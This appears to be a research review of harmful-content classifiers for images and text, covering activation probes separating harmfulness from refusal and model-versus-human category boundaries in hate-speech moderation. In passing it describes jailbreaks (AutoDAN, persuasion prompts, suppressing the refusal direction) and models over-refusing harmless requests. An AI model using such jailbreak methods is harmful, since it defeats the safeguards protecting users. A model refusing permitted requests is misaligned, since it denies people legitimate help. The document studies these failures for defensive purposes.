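All these error rates depend on the assumption that art should never count as unsafe. Riccio and colleagues acknowledge that this simplifies a disputed distinction, which also causes difficulty in legal tests of obscenity. A platform may decide otherwise. Singh and colleagues found Bluesky's "nudity" label on both life drawings and casual selfies, so a classifier that flags a life drawing for this label has not made an error.

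### What image filters do now

Researchers still use filters that match embeddings. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) evaluates generated pictures partly with Q16, a classifier that compares a picture's CLIP embedding with a fixed set of prompt embeddings. Q16 turns the similarities into probabilities, so the result depends on how the picture compares with all of those prompts together, not on a separate threshold for each.

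Zhang and colleagues' *Disciplined Diffusion* checks the user's prompt instead of the finished picture. A small network, trained on prompts labeled harmful or benign, adjusts the prompt's CLIP embedding so that the two groups lie further apart. The system then finds the nearest stored examples in each group, and a second small network turns the two distances into a safety score. If the score is too low, the system still generates a picture but blurs part of it. To find that part, it alters one patch of the picture at a time and measures how much the similarity to the harmful examples falls.

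On four sets of sexual prompts, this removed 96.7% to 99.7% of exposed body parts, compared with 71.2% to 74.7% for the 2022 filter. However, NudeNet counted the body parts, and its categories included bellies and armpits. The result therefore shows how well one learned concept of nudity suppresses what another detects, which is not quite the same as how well it suppresses pornography.

Large commercial systems increasingly use models that read a policy. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a system in which a language model first checks each request. A multimodal model, which handles both pictures and text, then checks the inputs and the finished image. OpenAI trained this second model to reason about the user's intent and the company's content policies. The company tested the system with difficult prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. With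 the larger set of safeguards in place, the Sunburst version of the generator showed an unsafe picture for 0.52% of the sexual prompts and 0.64% of the violent ones. Violence is thus no longer the kind of gap it was in 2022. The test included no harmless requests, so it can't measure how often the system blocks an innocent swimsuit picture.

A filter that reads a policy should change its decision when the policy changes. *SafeVision* (2025) presents an image filter that follows rules supplied by its user, without retraining. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability more generally by pairing 265 pictures with different policies. A medical policy might allow exposed nudity in an educational picture, while a family policy forbids it everywhere. Nearly every picture was acceptable under some policies and forbidden under others, so a model could not succeed by recognising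 nudity alone.

| System | Correct decisions | Score for changing with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 1.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard 7B | 78.1% | 72.1 |
| People | 89.0% | not measured |

The last column shows how often, out of 100, a model judged the same picture correctly under policies that called for opposite answers. Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 2 were built for safety, yet they almost never did this and got about half of all decisions right. They had apparently learned one fixed idea of an unsafe picture. Song and colleagues trained their own model on pairs in which only the policy differed, which helped a great deal, but its accuracy still fell from 86.3% on the kinds of policy it had trained on to 69.9% on new ones.

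Both faults of the 2022 filter still occur in tools that developers can buy or download. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared three of these tools with human ratings of 1,500 generated pictures. The eight raters all had a Greek cultural background, and other groups might have rated some pictures differently. OpenAI's moderation tool and ShieldGemma have no category for harmful stereotypes, and even their highest score across all categories did not distinguish pictures with such stereotypes from the rest. This gap comes from the developers' choice of concepts, as did the missing violence filter.

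ShieldGemma has a category for sexual content, but its scores ranked explicit pictures no better than chance. The researchers suspect that moderation tools learn mainly from real photographs and so struggle with generated ones. OpenAI's tool ranked the same pictures well. When it flagged a picture as sexual, it was right 98.2% of the time, but it caught only 30.4% of the pictures that raters considered at least mildly sexual. Its concept of sexual content was largely adequate for this test, and a lower threshold for flagging would have caught more of them.

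## Do models represent harm, or only its usual signs?

The Stable Diffusion filter probably blocked pictures of Donald Trump in a swimsuit because CLIP had learned an association largely unrelated to nudity. A detector that relies on a language model's activations could have the same weakness. Harmful requests often contain alarming words, and researchers who compile them tend to phrase them in similar ways. A probe that learned only these signs would pass most tests, but it would flag a programmer who asks how to kill a process and miss an attacker who avoids suspicious words.

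A better probe could avoid these mistakes if the model's activations represent something closer to harm itself as well as its usual signs. The developer would then have to find that representation. If the activations represent only the usual signs, better training examples for the probe won't help much.

### Harmfulness without refusal

Chat models refuse most harmful requests, so a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests may only track whether the model is about to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that harmfulness and refusal have different directions.

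The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because chat software adds formatting markers after the request. The model has the complete request available at both tokens. The researchers chose these tokens after noticing that models refused harmful requests much less often without the markers, which suggested that refusal forms at the markers.

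They then looked at the model's mistakes, meaning harmful requests it had answered and harmless ones it had refused. Harmful requests that the model refused formed one cluster of activations, and harmless requests that it answered formed another. The researchers checked which cluster the mistakes were closer to. At the last token of the request, harmful requests tended to lie near other harmful requests and harmless ones near other harmless ones, whether the model answered or refused. At the last token of the prompt, requests tended to lie near others that had received the same response.

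The model refused some harmless requests, presumably because they sounded dangerous. Yet at the end of these requests, its activations were closer to those for ordinary harmless requests than to those for harmful ones. If the activations carried only the usual signs of harm, they should have been closer to those for harmful requests.

The clusters don't settle what the later token encodes, as the researchers acknowledge in their online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. A model may refuse harmless requests because it has misclassified them as harmful, in which case the later token could also encode harm, but with mistakes.

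To test this, Zhao and colleagues used steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. The harmfulness direction was the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, measured at the end of the request. The refusal direction came from the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. But steering along either one made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers could not tell from a refusal which property had changed.

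The researchers therefore designed a "reply inversion" test, in which the two directions should push the answer in opposite ways. The prompt describes what a user wants to do and asks whether it could cause harm. The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the typical results with a cake and a bomb:

| The user wants to make | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
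|---|---|---|---|
| a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" (direction added) |
| a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" (direction added) |

The harmfulness direction makes a model refuse an ordinary request, but it makes the model answer "Certainly" when asked whether that request is harmful. The direction can't simply be promoting words of refusal, because then the model would have answered "No" to that question.

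The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. Adding the direction makes the model answer "No" for the bomb as well as the cake. Because "No" is a word of refusal, the direction may push towards it however the model assesses the request. The unchanged answer for the cake therefore doesn't show that the model's assessment stayed the same.

The test also doesn't show whether the harmfulness direction tracks harm or only its usual signs, because a direction for "sounds dangerous" would probably also change "No" to "Certainly".

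A more relevant result comes from Latent Guard, a detector that classifies a request by the cluster it falls into at its last token. Zhao and colleagues tested it on persuasion prompts, which surround a harmful request with arguments for answering it. On Qwen2, it classified 75% of these correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained specifically to detect unsafe content. Persuasion presumably removes or dilutes many of the usual signs of harm, so a detector that depended on them should have done badly. Latent Guard was also good at recognising harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, so it wasn't simply flagging everything.

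Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions also had "minimal impact" on the harmfulness signal, according to the abstract of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. (The researchers' online summary says at one point that the retrained models still view the instructions as "harmless", which must be a slip for "harmful", because the sentence before it calls the signal robust to such training.) Some of the structure may even predate safety training, since *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that directions from late in the pretraining of OLMo, an open model, could steer the finished chat model, though only modestly.

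Some jailbreaks seem to work by suppressing the signal along the refusal direction while the signal along the harmfulness direction stays high. To counter this, *HARC* (2026) trains models to couple the two directions.

### One direction or fifty-five?

"Harm" covers things as different as racial hatred and tax fraud, and a model need not represent them all in the same way. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 probes on Llama 3.1 8B, each for a different kind of harm, such as weapons or employment scams. Each probe learned to separate ten harmful prompts from ten ordinary instructions, and the probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out examples.

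A probe's weights define a direction, so the researchers could ask how many independent directions the 55 probes really used. They described the spread of the 55 directions with a set of perpendicular axes, ordered so that the first covers the most. If σₖ² is the share of the spread along axis k, up to a constant, the number of axes needed to cover 95% of it is

K = the smallest m for which (σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ 0.95

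K would be 53 if all the directions were equally long and at right angles to one another, but it was 1 in every layer except one. The 55 kinds of harm thus shared a single dominant direction, with small variations around it. But when the researchers removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left, accuracy was still about 87%, so a single direction doesn't capture all the information about harm in the activations.

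All 55 probes contrasted their harmful prompts with instructions from the same collection, Alpaca. Their common direction looks like a general concept of harm with many subtypes, but it could partly encode "unlike an Alpaca instruction", which can also be true of harmless prompts.

The words that triggered the probes partly support this suspicion. Many were relevant, such as "terrorism", but others were not, such as "the", "say" and "stopped". Nine of the ten words that scored highest for weapons at one layer, including "Halifax" and "spokesman", were also among the top ten for data theft at another. The directions also didn't group into the broader categories that people had defined for the 55 harms. On a mixture of new harmful prompts and school mathematics problems, the combined probes averaged only 65% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

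The dominant direction affects what Llama produces. Steering against it reduced the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method, from 94% to 50%. On Qwen2 7B, the attack always succeeded, with or without steering. The study is probably evidence that different harms share a direction in some models, but ten prompts per category are probably too few to isolate it.

### High scores on familiar prompts

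Recent probes score much better than 65%. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained probes on the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B and reached F1 scores of 99.1, 82.7 and 83.5 on three collections of prompts and conversations. They conclude that the model's activations already contain information about safety.

The 99.1 is less impressive than it looks because the researchers used only the plain prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection known for prompts that disguise their purpose. In all three cases, they also trained and tested on different parts of the same collection, so a probe that had learned the collection's style could do well.

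*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SIREN, a detector that selects the most informative numbers from every layer of a model and combines them. Across seven benchmarks, SIREN averaged F1 scores between 85.6 and 86.7, depending on the model it used. Specialised guard models built from the same starting models averaged between 70.7 and 83.4. SIREN was trained on examples from all seven benchmarks, which probably helped.

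Jiao and colleagues also tested SIREN on Think, a benchmark absent from its training. Think contains reasoning that models produced in response to harmful prompts, and people labeled each example safe or unsafe. Since all the prompts were harmful, an alarming topic alone shouldn't separate the safe examples from the unsafe ones. SIREN still beat the guard models, by an average of 11.2% in F1 for the largest pair. Jiao and colleagues speculate that models acquire "universal concepts of harmfulness" from the variety of text they train on. The result on Think is consistent with this, but guard models may also rely on surface signs, so beating them doesn't test the idea directly.

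### What happens on unfamiliar prompts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models from three families, using Alpaca for harmless prompts and one of two collections for harmful ones. Accuracy was always above 98% on new prompts from the same collections, but it dropped sharply on harmful prompts from other collections. For example, the accuracy of a probe on Llama 3.1 70B fell from 99.4% to 0.4%.

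The probe's accuracy of 0.4% on AdvBench is far below chance. AdvBench contains only harmful prompts, and the probe classified nearly all of them as harmless. It also correctly classified 94.6% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, another collection it had not trained on. It had apparently learned to recognise ForbiddenQuestions, the one collection of harmful prompts it trained on, and treated almost everything else as harmless. Probes trained on the other harmful collection, BeaverTails, did somewhat better, detecting between 12% and 43% of the prompts in AdvBench.

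The researchers checked how much understanding the original test required by giving it to naive Bayes classifiers, which count words and short sequences of words and have no access to a model's activations. Their accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%. Probes on a model's first layer, where it has done very little processing, also reached 94% to 98% on familiar prompts. Both results show that a classifier can pass the test without any concept of harm, though they don't prove that the probes on later layers passed it that way.

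For more direct evidence, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in the harmful prompts while keeping the structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then tested probes trained on the original prompts on these cleaned versions.

On a small Gemma model with AdvBench prompts, one probe's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 24.4% when the harmful content was removed from the prompts. The cleaned prompts are benign, so the correct answer is "harmless", and an accuracy of 24.4% means that the probe still flagged about three quarters of them as harmful. It had responded largely to the way the prompts were written.

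A further step supports this reading. GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts, keeping their innocent content but changing the phrasing, and the probe's accuracy rose to 82.7%. For the Llama and Qwen models in this test, it rose to between 96% and 100%. (Some cleaned prompts were probably odd, since GPT-4o had instructions to choose similar-sounding substitutes, such as "book" for "bomb". Odd wording might account for a few of the false alarms, but hardly for three quarters.)

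Individual words also affected the probes. XSTest includes innocent questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these questions. A filter with that error rate would be of little use to programmers, and its mistakes would be hard to predict from its accuracy on the original test.

### Why a failed probe doesn't show a missing concept

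These experiments are strong evidence that the probes had learned surface patterns, but it doesn't follow that the models have no concept of harm. Wang and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, though they suggest that structure influences the activations more than meaning does.

A probe can miss a concept that is present in a model's activations. Suppose the activations contain two numbers. The first measures, from 0 to 4, how closely a prompt's phrasing resembles that of typical harmful prompts. The second is 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if it is not. In the probe's training examples, all harmful prompts have the typical phrasing, so they are at (4, 1), and all harmless ones are at (0, 0).

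Subtracting the averages gives (4, 1), or about (0.97, 0.24) after dividing by its length. With a threshold of 2.06, halfway between the averages, the probe classifies every familiar prompt correctly. But it flags a cleaned prompt, which has the typical phrasing but no harm, because that prompt is at (4, 0) and scores 3.88. It also misses a harmful request in ordinary phrasing, which is at (0, 1) and scores only 0.24. The second number alone would classify all four kinds of prompt correctly.

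The problem is the training examples, in which phrasing and harm always occurred together. The labels therefore couldn't show which one mattered, and the direction leaned towards phrasing because phrasing varied more. If the developer adds equal numbers of the two missing kinds of prompt, harmful ones without the phrasing and harmless ones with it, the averages become (2, 1) for harmful and (2, 0) for harmless. Subtracting them gives (0, 1), the direction of harm alone, even though the model hasn't changed.

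Wang and colleagues also plotted the models' activations in two dimensions and found that harmful prompts and their cleaned versions lay together. However, they used principal component analysis, which shows the directions in which activations vary most. In the example above, those directions would mainly reflect phrasing, and a smaller difference in harm could fail to appear in the plot.

They also asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful. The models classified between 96.5% and 99.8% of the harmful prompts correctly, and almost all of the harmless ones. The researchers conclude that models understand harm and that the probes failed to use this understanding. They're probably right, but the evidence is weaker than it seems, because the models were classifying prompts from the original collections, which word counts can separate almost as well. The models had not been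 trained to classify these examples, so they were less likely to exploit the collections' quirks, but they could still have relied on alarming words. Asking them about the cleaned prompts and the XSTest questions would have been a fairer comparison with the probes.

### Experiments that separate the two readings

If a model represents harm but a probe misses it because harm and its usual signs occur together in the training examples, a probe trained on examples that separate them should succeed on the same activations. If the model represents only the usual signs, the new probe should fail too.

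One way to improve the examples is to mix many collections, so that no single style goes with harm. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, gathered 18 collections of harmful requests, jailbreaks, other attacks and harmless prompts, then repeatedly trained a probe on all but one and tested it on the one left out. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe did noticeably worse in this test than in an ordinary one but still worked well, scoring a random malicious prompt above a random benign one 91.2% of the time, compared with 99.6%.

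Wang and colleagues also used the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, so their results can be compared with Fomin's. Their two probes caught 15.2% and 41.7% of AdvBench, while Fomin's caught 90.8%. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful text, theirs caught 7.5% and 29.0%, and Fomin's caught 42.8%. The model evidently contained more usable information than the narrower probes detected. Some of the improvement may only reflect a wider range of familiar styles, though, and missing more than half of HarmBench is still a poor result.

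Fomin also found that the usual signs of harm are hard to separate from harm itself. A classifier using the activations correctly identified a prompt's source collection 89.1% of the time. Removing the directions that best identified the collection made detection 1.75 percentage points worse overall, though it should have helped if those directions carried only irrelevant style. Detection improved by 21.4 points on one collection and worsened by 34.4 on another. Between 28% and 44% of the most heavily weighted features, depending on the model, lost much of their value when a single collection was missing from training. Removing these features from the Llama probe barely changed its score, so Fomin doesn't claim that they caused the gap.

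A stricter test uses harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained one probe on AdvBench and Alpaca, and another on XSTest, which pairs harmless questions that sound alarming with harmful counterparts. (The paper once calls the harmful counterparts "safe", apparently by mistake.) With Qwen2.5 7B, the XSTest probe ranked a harmful English prompt above a harmless one 99.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues' probes had flagged about half of XSTest's harmless questions, so training on the hard cases seems to explain the better result.

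The best layer for the probe was also later for the hard prompts. In Qwen, which has 28 layers, the most accurate English probe was at layer 13 for the easy prompts and layer 23 for the hard ones. In a second model, Aya Expanse, which has 32 layers, the best layer moved from 3 to 20. We would expect this if early layers are enough to detect the usual signs of harm, but the model needs more processing to work out what a request means.

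I would be tempting to stop there, but one control is missing.

Balani and Panda checked that prompt length could not separate the two halves of XSTest, but they did not check whether counts of individual words could. Harmful and innocent versions of a question differ in at least a word or two, and a probe might learn those words. They also cite a less encouraging study by Schwarz (2026), in which a difference-of-averages probe fell from at least 99.6% to between 59% and 69% on harmful and harmless prompts with matching topics and wording. This drop fits the false alarms on matched pairs in *The Entanglement Wall*. Subtracting averages is cruder than training a probe, which may explain part of the disagreement, but the choice of prompts could matter just as much.

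Results are more mixed in other languages. Balani and Panda translated the prompts into nine languages and applied the English probes without retraining them. The table shows how often a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one with Qwen2.5 7B. Guessing would give 50%.

| Language | Easy prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| French | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Hindi | 100.0% | 93.1% |
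| Telugu | 99.8% | 79.1% |
| Swahili | 99.1% | 78.6% |
| Amharic | 97.7% | 56.1% |

Poor translation can't explain all of this. Telugu and Vietnamese translations were of similar quality by an automatic measure, but the score fell by about 21 points in Telugu and 2 in Vietnamese. Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself degrades in languages with little training data.

That conclusion goes too far. The probes were trained only on English, so their failure in Amharic shows only that the English direction doesn't work there. The model might represent harmfulness in Amharic along a different direction. Training a probe on hard Amharic prompts would test this. If that probe also failed, there would be a much stronger case that the model's concept of harm in Amharic is missing or very weak.

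A successful probe shows only that the activations contain information about harm, not that the model uses it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tests these separately in 23 languages. It scores prompts along the harmfulness direction to test whether harm is detectable, and adds or removes the direction to test whether this changes refusal. It attributes safety failures in low-resource languages to what models do with the representation. Balani and Panda object that the harmless prompts were too easy for the study to show that the representation was intact.

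On balance, the evidence suggests that current chat models represent something closer to harm than to its usual signs, at least in English. The best evidence is that models refused some harmless requests but still grouped them internally with other harmless ones, and that probes succeeded on XSTest. Neither study settles the question alone. Zhao and colleagues showed that steering with their direction changes a model's answers about harm, but they did not build it from matched prompts. Balani and Panda did use matched prompts, but haven't tested the result by steering. If a direction built from matched prompts also worked on a new matched collection and reversed the model's answers in the reply inversion test, it would be much harder to explain as a collection of signs.

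## Where do model and human boundaries come apart?

A model can represent harm itself, not just its usual signs, and still classify some outputs differently than people would. Similarly, people who know what furniture is may disagree about whether bookends count. Psychologists have collected such judgements about everyday categories for decades, so researchers can compare models with people on categories less contested than harm.

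### Chairs, cucumbers and bookends

McCloskey and Glucksberg, in *Natural categories* (1978), asked thirty college students whether each of 540 items belonged to a named category, and asked them again in a second session. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed with one another about bookends, and often changed their own answers in the second session. Bookends have intermediate typicality, meaning people consider them neither a good example of furniture nor a clear non-example.

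Hampton (1998) reanalysed these data in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* and found that the chance of a "yes" rose with typicality along a threshold curve, with some systematic exceptions. In his model, a person judges how similar an item is to an idealised member of the category and says "yes" if the similarity passes a threshold. A detector with a direction and a threshold works in much the same way. A small error in similarity can reverse the answer for items near the threshold but not for items far from it. A model that misjudges typicality can therefore agree with people about clear cases, such as chairs and cucumbers, and still disagree about many borderline ones, such as bookends.

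Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 models with human data, including McCloskey and Glucksberg's, on 1,049 items in 34 categories. For the first of their two measures, an algorithm grouped items with similar embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories. They then used adjusted mutual information to measure how well the clusters matched the human categories, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means identical. The models averaged about 0.45 with embeddings from the input layer and about 0.55 with those from their best layer, so they grouped the items much as people do, though far from perfectly.

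The second measure compares how models and people order items within a category. The researchers ranked the items in each category by their cosine similarity to the category's name, such as "robin" to "bird". They compared this ranking with people's typicality ratings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. Most models scored below 0.2. A model can put robins and penguins in the same cluster, which is all the first measure requires, and still place "penguin" closer than "robin" to "bird".

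The layers that grouped items best also tended to match human typicality judgments less well than the input layer did. A developer who chooses which layer to probe by accuracy on clear cases may therefore choose one that ranks borderline cases badly, although nobody has tested this for harm.

Shani and colleagues needed access to embeddings, so they couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude. Results also depend on how a model is queried. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) found low alignment between models and Italian speakers on more specific categories, but it also cites work in which ChatGPT, when asked directly for typicality ratings, did about as well as human participants, at 0.60 to 0.64. The weak correlations are therefore a bigger concern for filters that measure distances between embeddings than for systems that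 ask a model for its judgement.

### Is a killing a better example of harm than a slap?

People treat harm as a graded category too. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, tested 23 open models on a large collection of crowd-sourced moral judgements, which they sorted into ten categories such as care, harm and betrayal. For each category, they averaged a model's activations for the most typical actions to get a prototype. They then checked whether actions that people judged more typical lay closer to it. At each model's best layer, the correlation averaged 0.37 across all models and categories, and it never exceeded 0.55. This is better than most of the results for birds and furniture, but it still leaves much of the human ordering unexplained. (Each human score came from a single annotator, so some of the mismatch is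 probably noise in the human data.)

The prototypes for care and harm also pointed in broadly similar directions in 18 of the 23 models, with an average cosine similarity of 0.31. Li and colleagues conclude that most models failed to separate the two, which is too strong because two averages can point in similar directions and still be far enough apart for a probe to distinguish them. Acts of care and harm often involve the same subjects, such as injury and illness, which might be enough to explain the similarity.

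The researchers also trained four models to give the verdicts that people had given on these actions. Accuracy on new actions rose quickly to between 69% and 78%, but the similarities between actions inside the models matched the human ones no better than before. A model can therefore learn to give people's answers without learning to group the cases as people do, and safety tests that use familiar questions won't reveal the difference.

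### The same sentence about different groups

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested whether language models show what psychologists call measurement invariance when they classify hate speech. An instrument has this property if it measures the same thing in the same way for every group. A bathroom scale that reads correctly for men but two kilograms light for women lacks it, so the scale can't reliably compare men's weights with women's, even if its average error is small.

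They used HateCheck, a set of short test sentences with human-checked labels. It includes 421 templates, 325 of them hateful, that each have seven versions differing only in the group mentioned: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants. If a model applies one concept of hate, changing the group should not change its classification.

For each template t and group g, let e be 1 if the model gets that version wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The excess error for the group is

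Δ_g = the average over templates of (e_tg − the mean of e_th over the other six groups h)

A template contributes 1 if the model misses the version about women but catches the other six, and 0 if it misses all seven, because the sentence is then hard whichever group it names. The measure therefore isolates the effect of the group's name.

On the hateful templates, Hy4 Preview missed statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the average for the other groups, or about 27 more statements. For DeepSeek Flash, the gap was 4.4 points. Yet all four models in the study had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on hateful and on non-hateful sentences) above 95%. With seven groups of equal size, an 8.3-point gap for one group raises the overall miss rate by about 1.2 points and lowers balanced accuracy by only about 0.6 points, which is too little to notice.

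The models also had to explain their verdicts. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech against a group, but it described the same sentence about women as "personal dislike toward a specific individual". Wang and Song found this kind of contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women but caught another version. They acknowledge that a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its verdict, but here the stated criterion changed along with the verdict.

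A written definition didn't remove the gap. When the researchers added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, the excess for women fell to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek. Neither fall was statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The definition made Hy4 worse on immigrants, whose excess rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition mentions national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and this omission was Hy4's stated reason for passing some statements it had previously flagged.

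Wang and Song describe the weakness as structural because researchers found a similar gap in older classifiers in 2021. But their fourth model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, missed only two of the hateful statements about women, so current models can avoid it. All four models come from Chinese companies, and the sentences are short, artificial and in English, so the size of the gap for other models and other kinds of text is unknown.

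### When models disagree with one another

Many papers state that different models draw the line in different places, so a platform's choice of model can affect what counts as harmful. In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) report from earlier work that language models "often disagree markedly" about the same content, but they give no figures. Wang and Song attribute a similar claim to *Model-Dependent Moderation* by Fasching and Lelkes (2025), who describe their study as the first large comparison of its kind.

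Fasching and Lelkes had seven systems score more than 1.3 million sentences built from templates. The systems included moderation tools from OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective API, and general models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since overtaken by newer versions. Each of 125 groups was the target of the same 7,668 hostile sentences, whose average score ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's tool. For hostile sentences about "woke people", OpenAI's tool averaged 0.417 and Mistral's 0.943.

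The systems use different scales and thresholds, so these gaps are not the same as disagreements about whether a sentence is hateful. Mistral's tool flagged sentences scoring above about 0.63, and OpenAI's flagged those above about 0.40. A score of 0.5 therefore meant "hateful" from OpenAI but "acceptable" from Mistral. Some of the difference in averages could disappear if each system had a suitable threshold.

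The order of the scores is more informative, because Claude rated friendly sentences containing slurs as more hateful than open hostility to Christians, and OpenAI's tool did the reverse. Claude gave sentences that praised a group but named it with a racial slur between 0.855 and 0.998, and gave hostile sentences about Christians an average of 0.642. OpenAI's tool gave the first kind at most 0.142 and the second 0.814. The two systems could agree on both kinds only if their thresholds were both low enough to flag both kinds or both high enough to flag neither. Mistral's tool scored positive sentences about white nationalists above 0.99, apparently because of the group they mentioned.

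Commercial classifiers of news articles show a similar pattern. Advertisers pay "brand safety" services to keep their advertisements away from unsuitable stories. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) compares three of these services, which disagreed on 41.57% of the articles that all three had rated. The services differed in more than strictness. IAS flagged articles most often and Oracle least often, yet IAS passed about twenty articles that Oracle flagged.

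Majumdar and colleagues gave models Bluesky's policy, but the models still disagreed about some posts. When the models agreed on a label, they also cited similar rules. For Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5, the correlation between how often each cited the various rules was 0.87 when they agreed and 0.48 when they disagreed. This suggests that the models were applying different parts of the policy, not just the same part more or less strictly. Some of the drop is automatic, though, because a model that labels a post "porn" will naturally cite the rule about porn.

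### What an average hides

Most real traffic consists of clear cases, which inflates agreement rates. Suppose a platform compares a model's verdicts with those of its reviewers on 10,000 outputs. The model agrees with the reviewers on 99.5% of the 9,500 clear cases but on only 60% of the 500 borderline ones.

| | Outputs | Agreement | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,500 | 99.5% | 47.5 |
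| Borderline | 500 | 60% | 200 |
| All | 10,000 | about 97.5% | 247.5 |

Overall agreement is 97.5%, but about four fifths of the disagreements (200 of 247.5) come from the borderline outputs, which are only a twentieth of the total. If the model tossed a coin on every borderline output, agreement on those outputs would fall to 50%, but overall agreement would only drop to about 97.0%. The overall figure is therefore nearly useless for judging how a model handles borderline cases. It also depends heavily on the mix of cases. On a test with equal numbers of clear and borderline outputs, the same model would score about 80%.

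The 60% needs a comparison of its own. If two reviewers also agree with each other on only 60% of the borderline outputs, the model departs from each of them no more than they depart from each other. If they agree on 90%, the model is drawing a line that the reviewers don't recognise. (Reviewers from different communities may draw different lines as well.)

Moderators can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) sorts moderation decisions by whether several moderating agents reach the same verdict and whether their reasoning is similar. It calls cases with the same verdict but different reasoning "divergent agreement." An agreement rate counts these cases as successes, although the agents may reach different verdicts when a case satisfies only one line of reasoning.

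### Three kinds of mismatch

In *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, Verheyen and Storms (2013) distinguish two ways people can disagree about a category. Two people may both think that a sport must be strenuous but differ on how strenuous, so that one includes hiking and the other doesn't. Or one may care about effort and the other about rules, so that the first considers hiking a better example of a sport than darts and the second thinks the opposite. The researchers found both kinds of disagreement in 250 students' answers about eight categories.

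The first kind corresponds to a wrong threshold. In the second kind, a model may either ignore a distinction that people make or group cases by something that people consider irrelevant. The table shows invented scores from three systems that flag anything above 0.5. The correct verdicts follow HateCheck, which counts abuse as hate speech only if it targets a protected group.

| Statement | Correct verdict | Wrong threshold | Missing distinction | Grouping people do not use |
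|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, about Muslims | Hateful | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The same, about women | Hateful | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Abuse of one person, no group mentioned | Not hateful | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Complaint about the weather | Not hateful | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Moving the threshold corrects every error only in the first system. At a threshold of 0.4, that system classifies all four statements correctly, because both hateful statements score higher than the other two. A single threshold can reproduce people's judgments only if every case they consider harmful scores above every case they consider harmless. The OpenAI image tool that ranked sexual pictures well but caught fewer than a third of them came close to meeting this condition.

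Giving a model an instruction can have much the same effect as moving its threshold. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, told small language models to adopt different Myers-Briggs personality types, then asked them whether tweets were hate speech. With one personality, Qwen2.5 7B leaned towards "yes" for every one of about 20,600 tweets. With another, its answer changed for 63% of them, so it must have said "yes" to only about 37%. This looks like a change in how readily the model says "yes". A new threshold could undo it if the model still ranked the tweets in roughly the same order, but the researchers don't report whether it did.

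In the second system, hatred of a group and abuse of one person have the same score, so any threshold flags both or neither. Wang and Song found a real example, in which all four of their models made the same mistake on 26 sentences, when chance would predict about 3. Of these, 24 were attacks on individuals or unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage", which HateCheck labels as not hateful but every model classified as hate speech. The models could evidently tell individuals from groups, since some of them used that distinction to classify hateful statements about women as not hateful, but they didn't apply it to these attacks.

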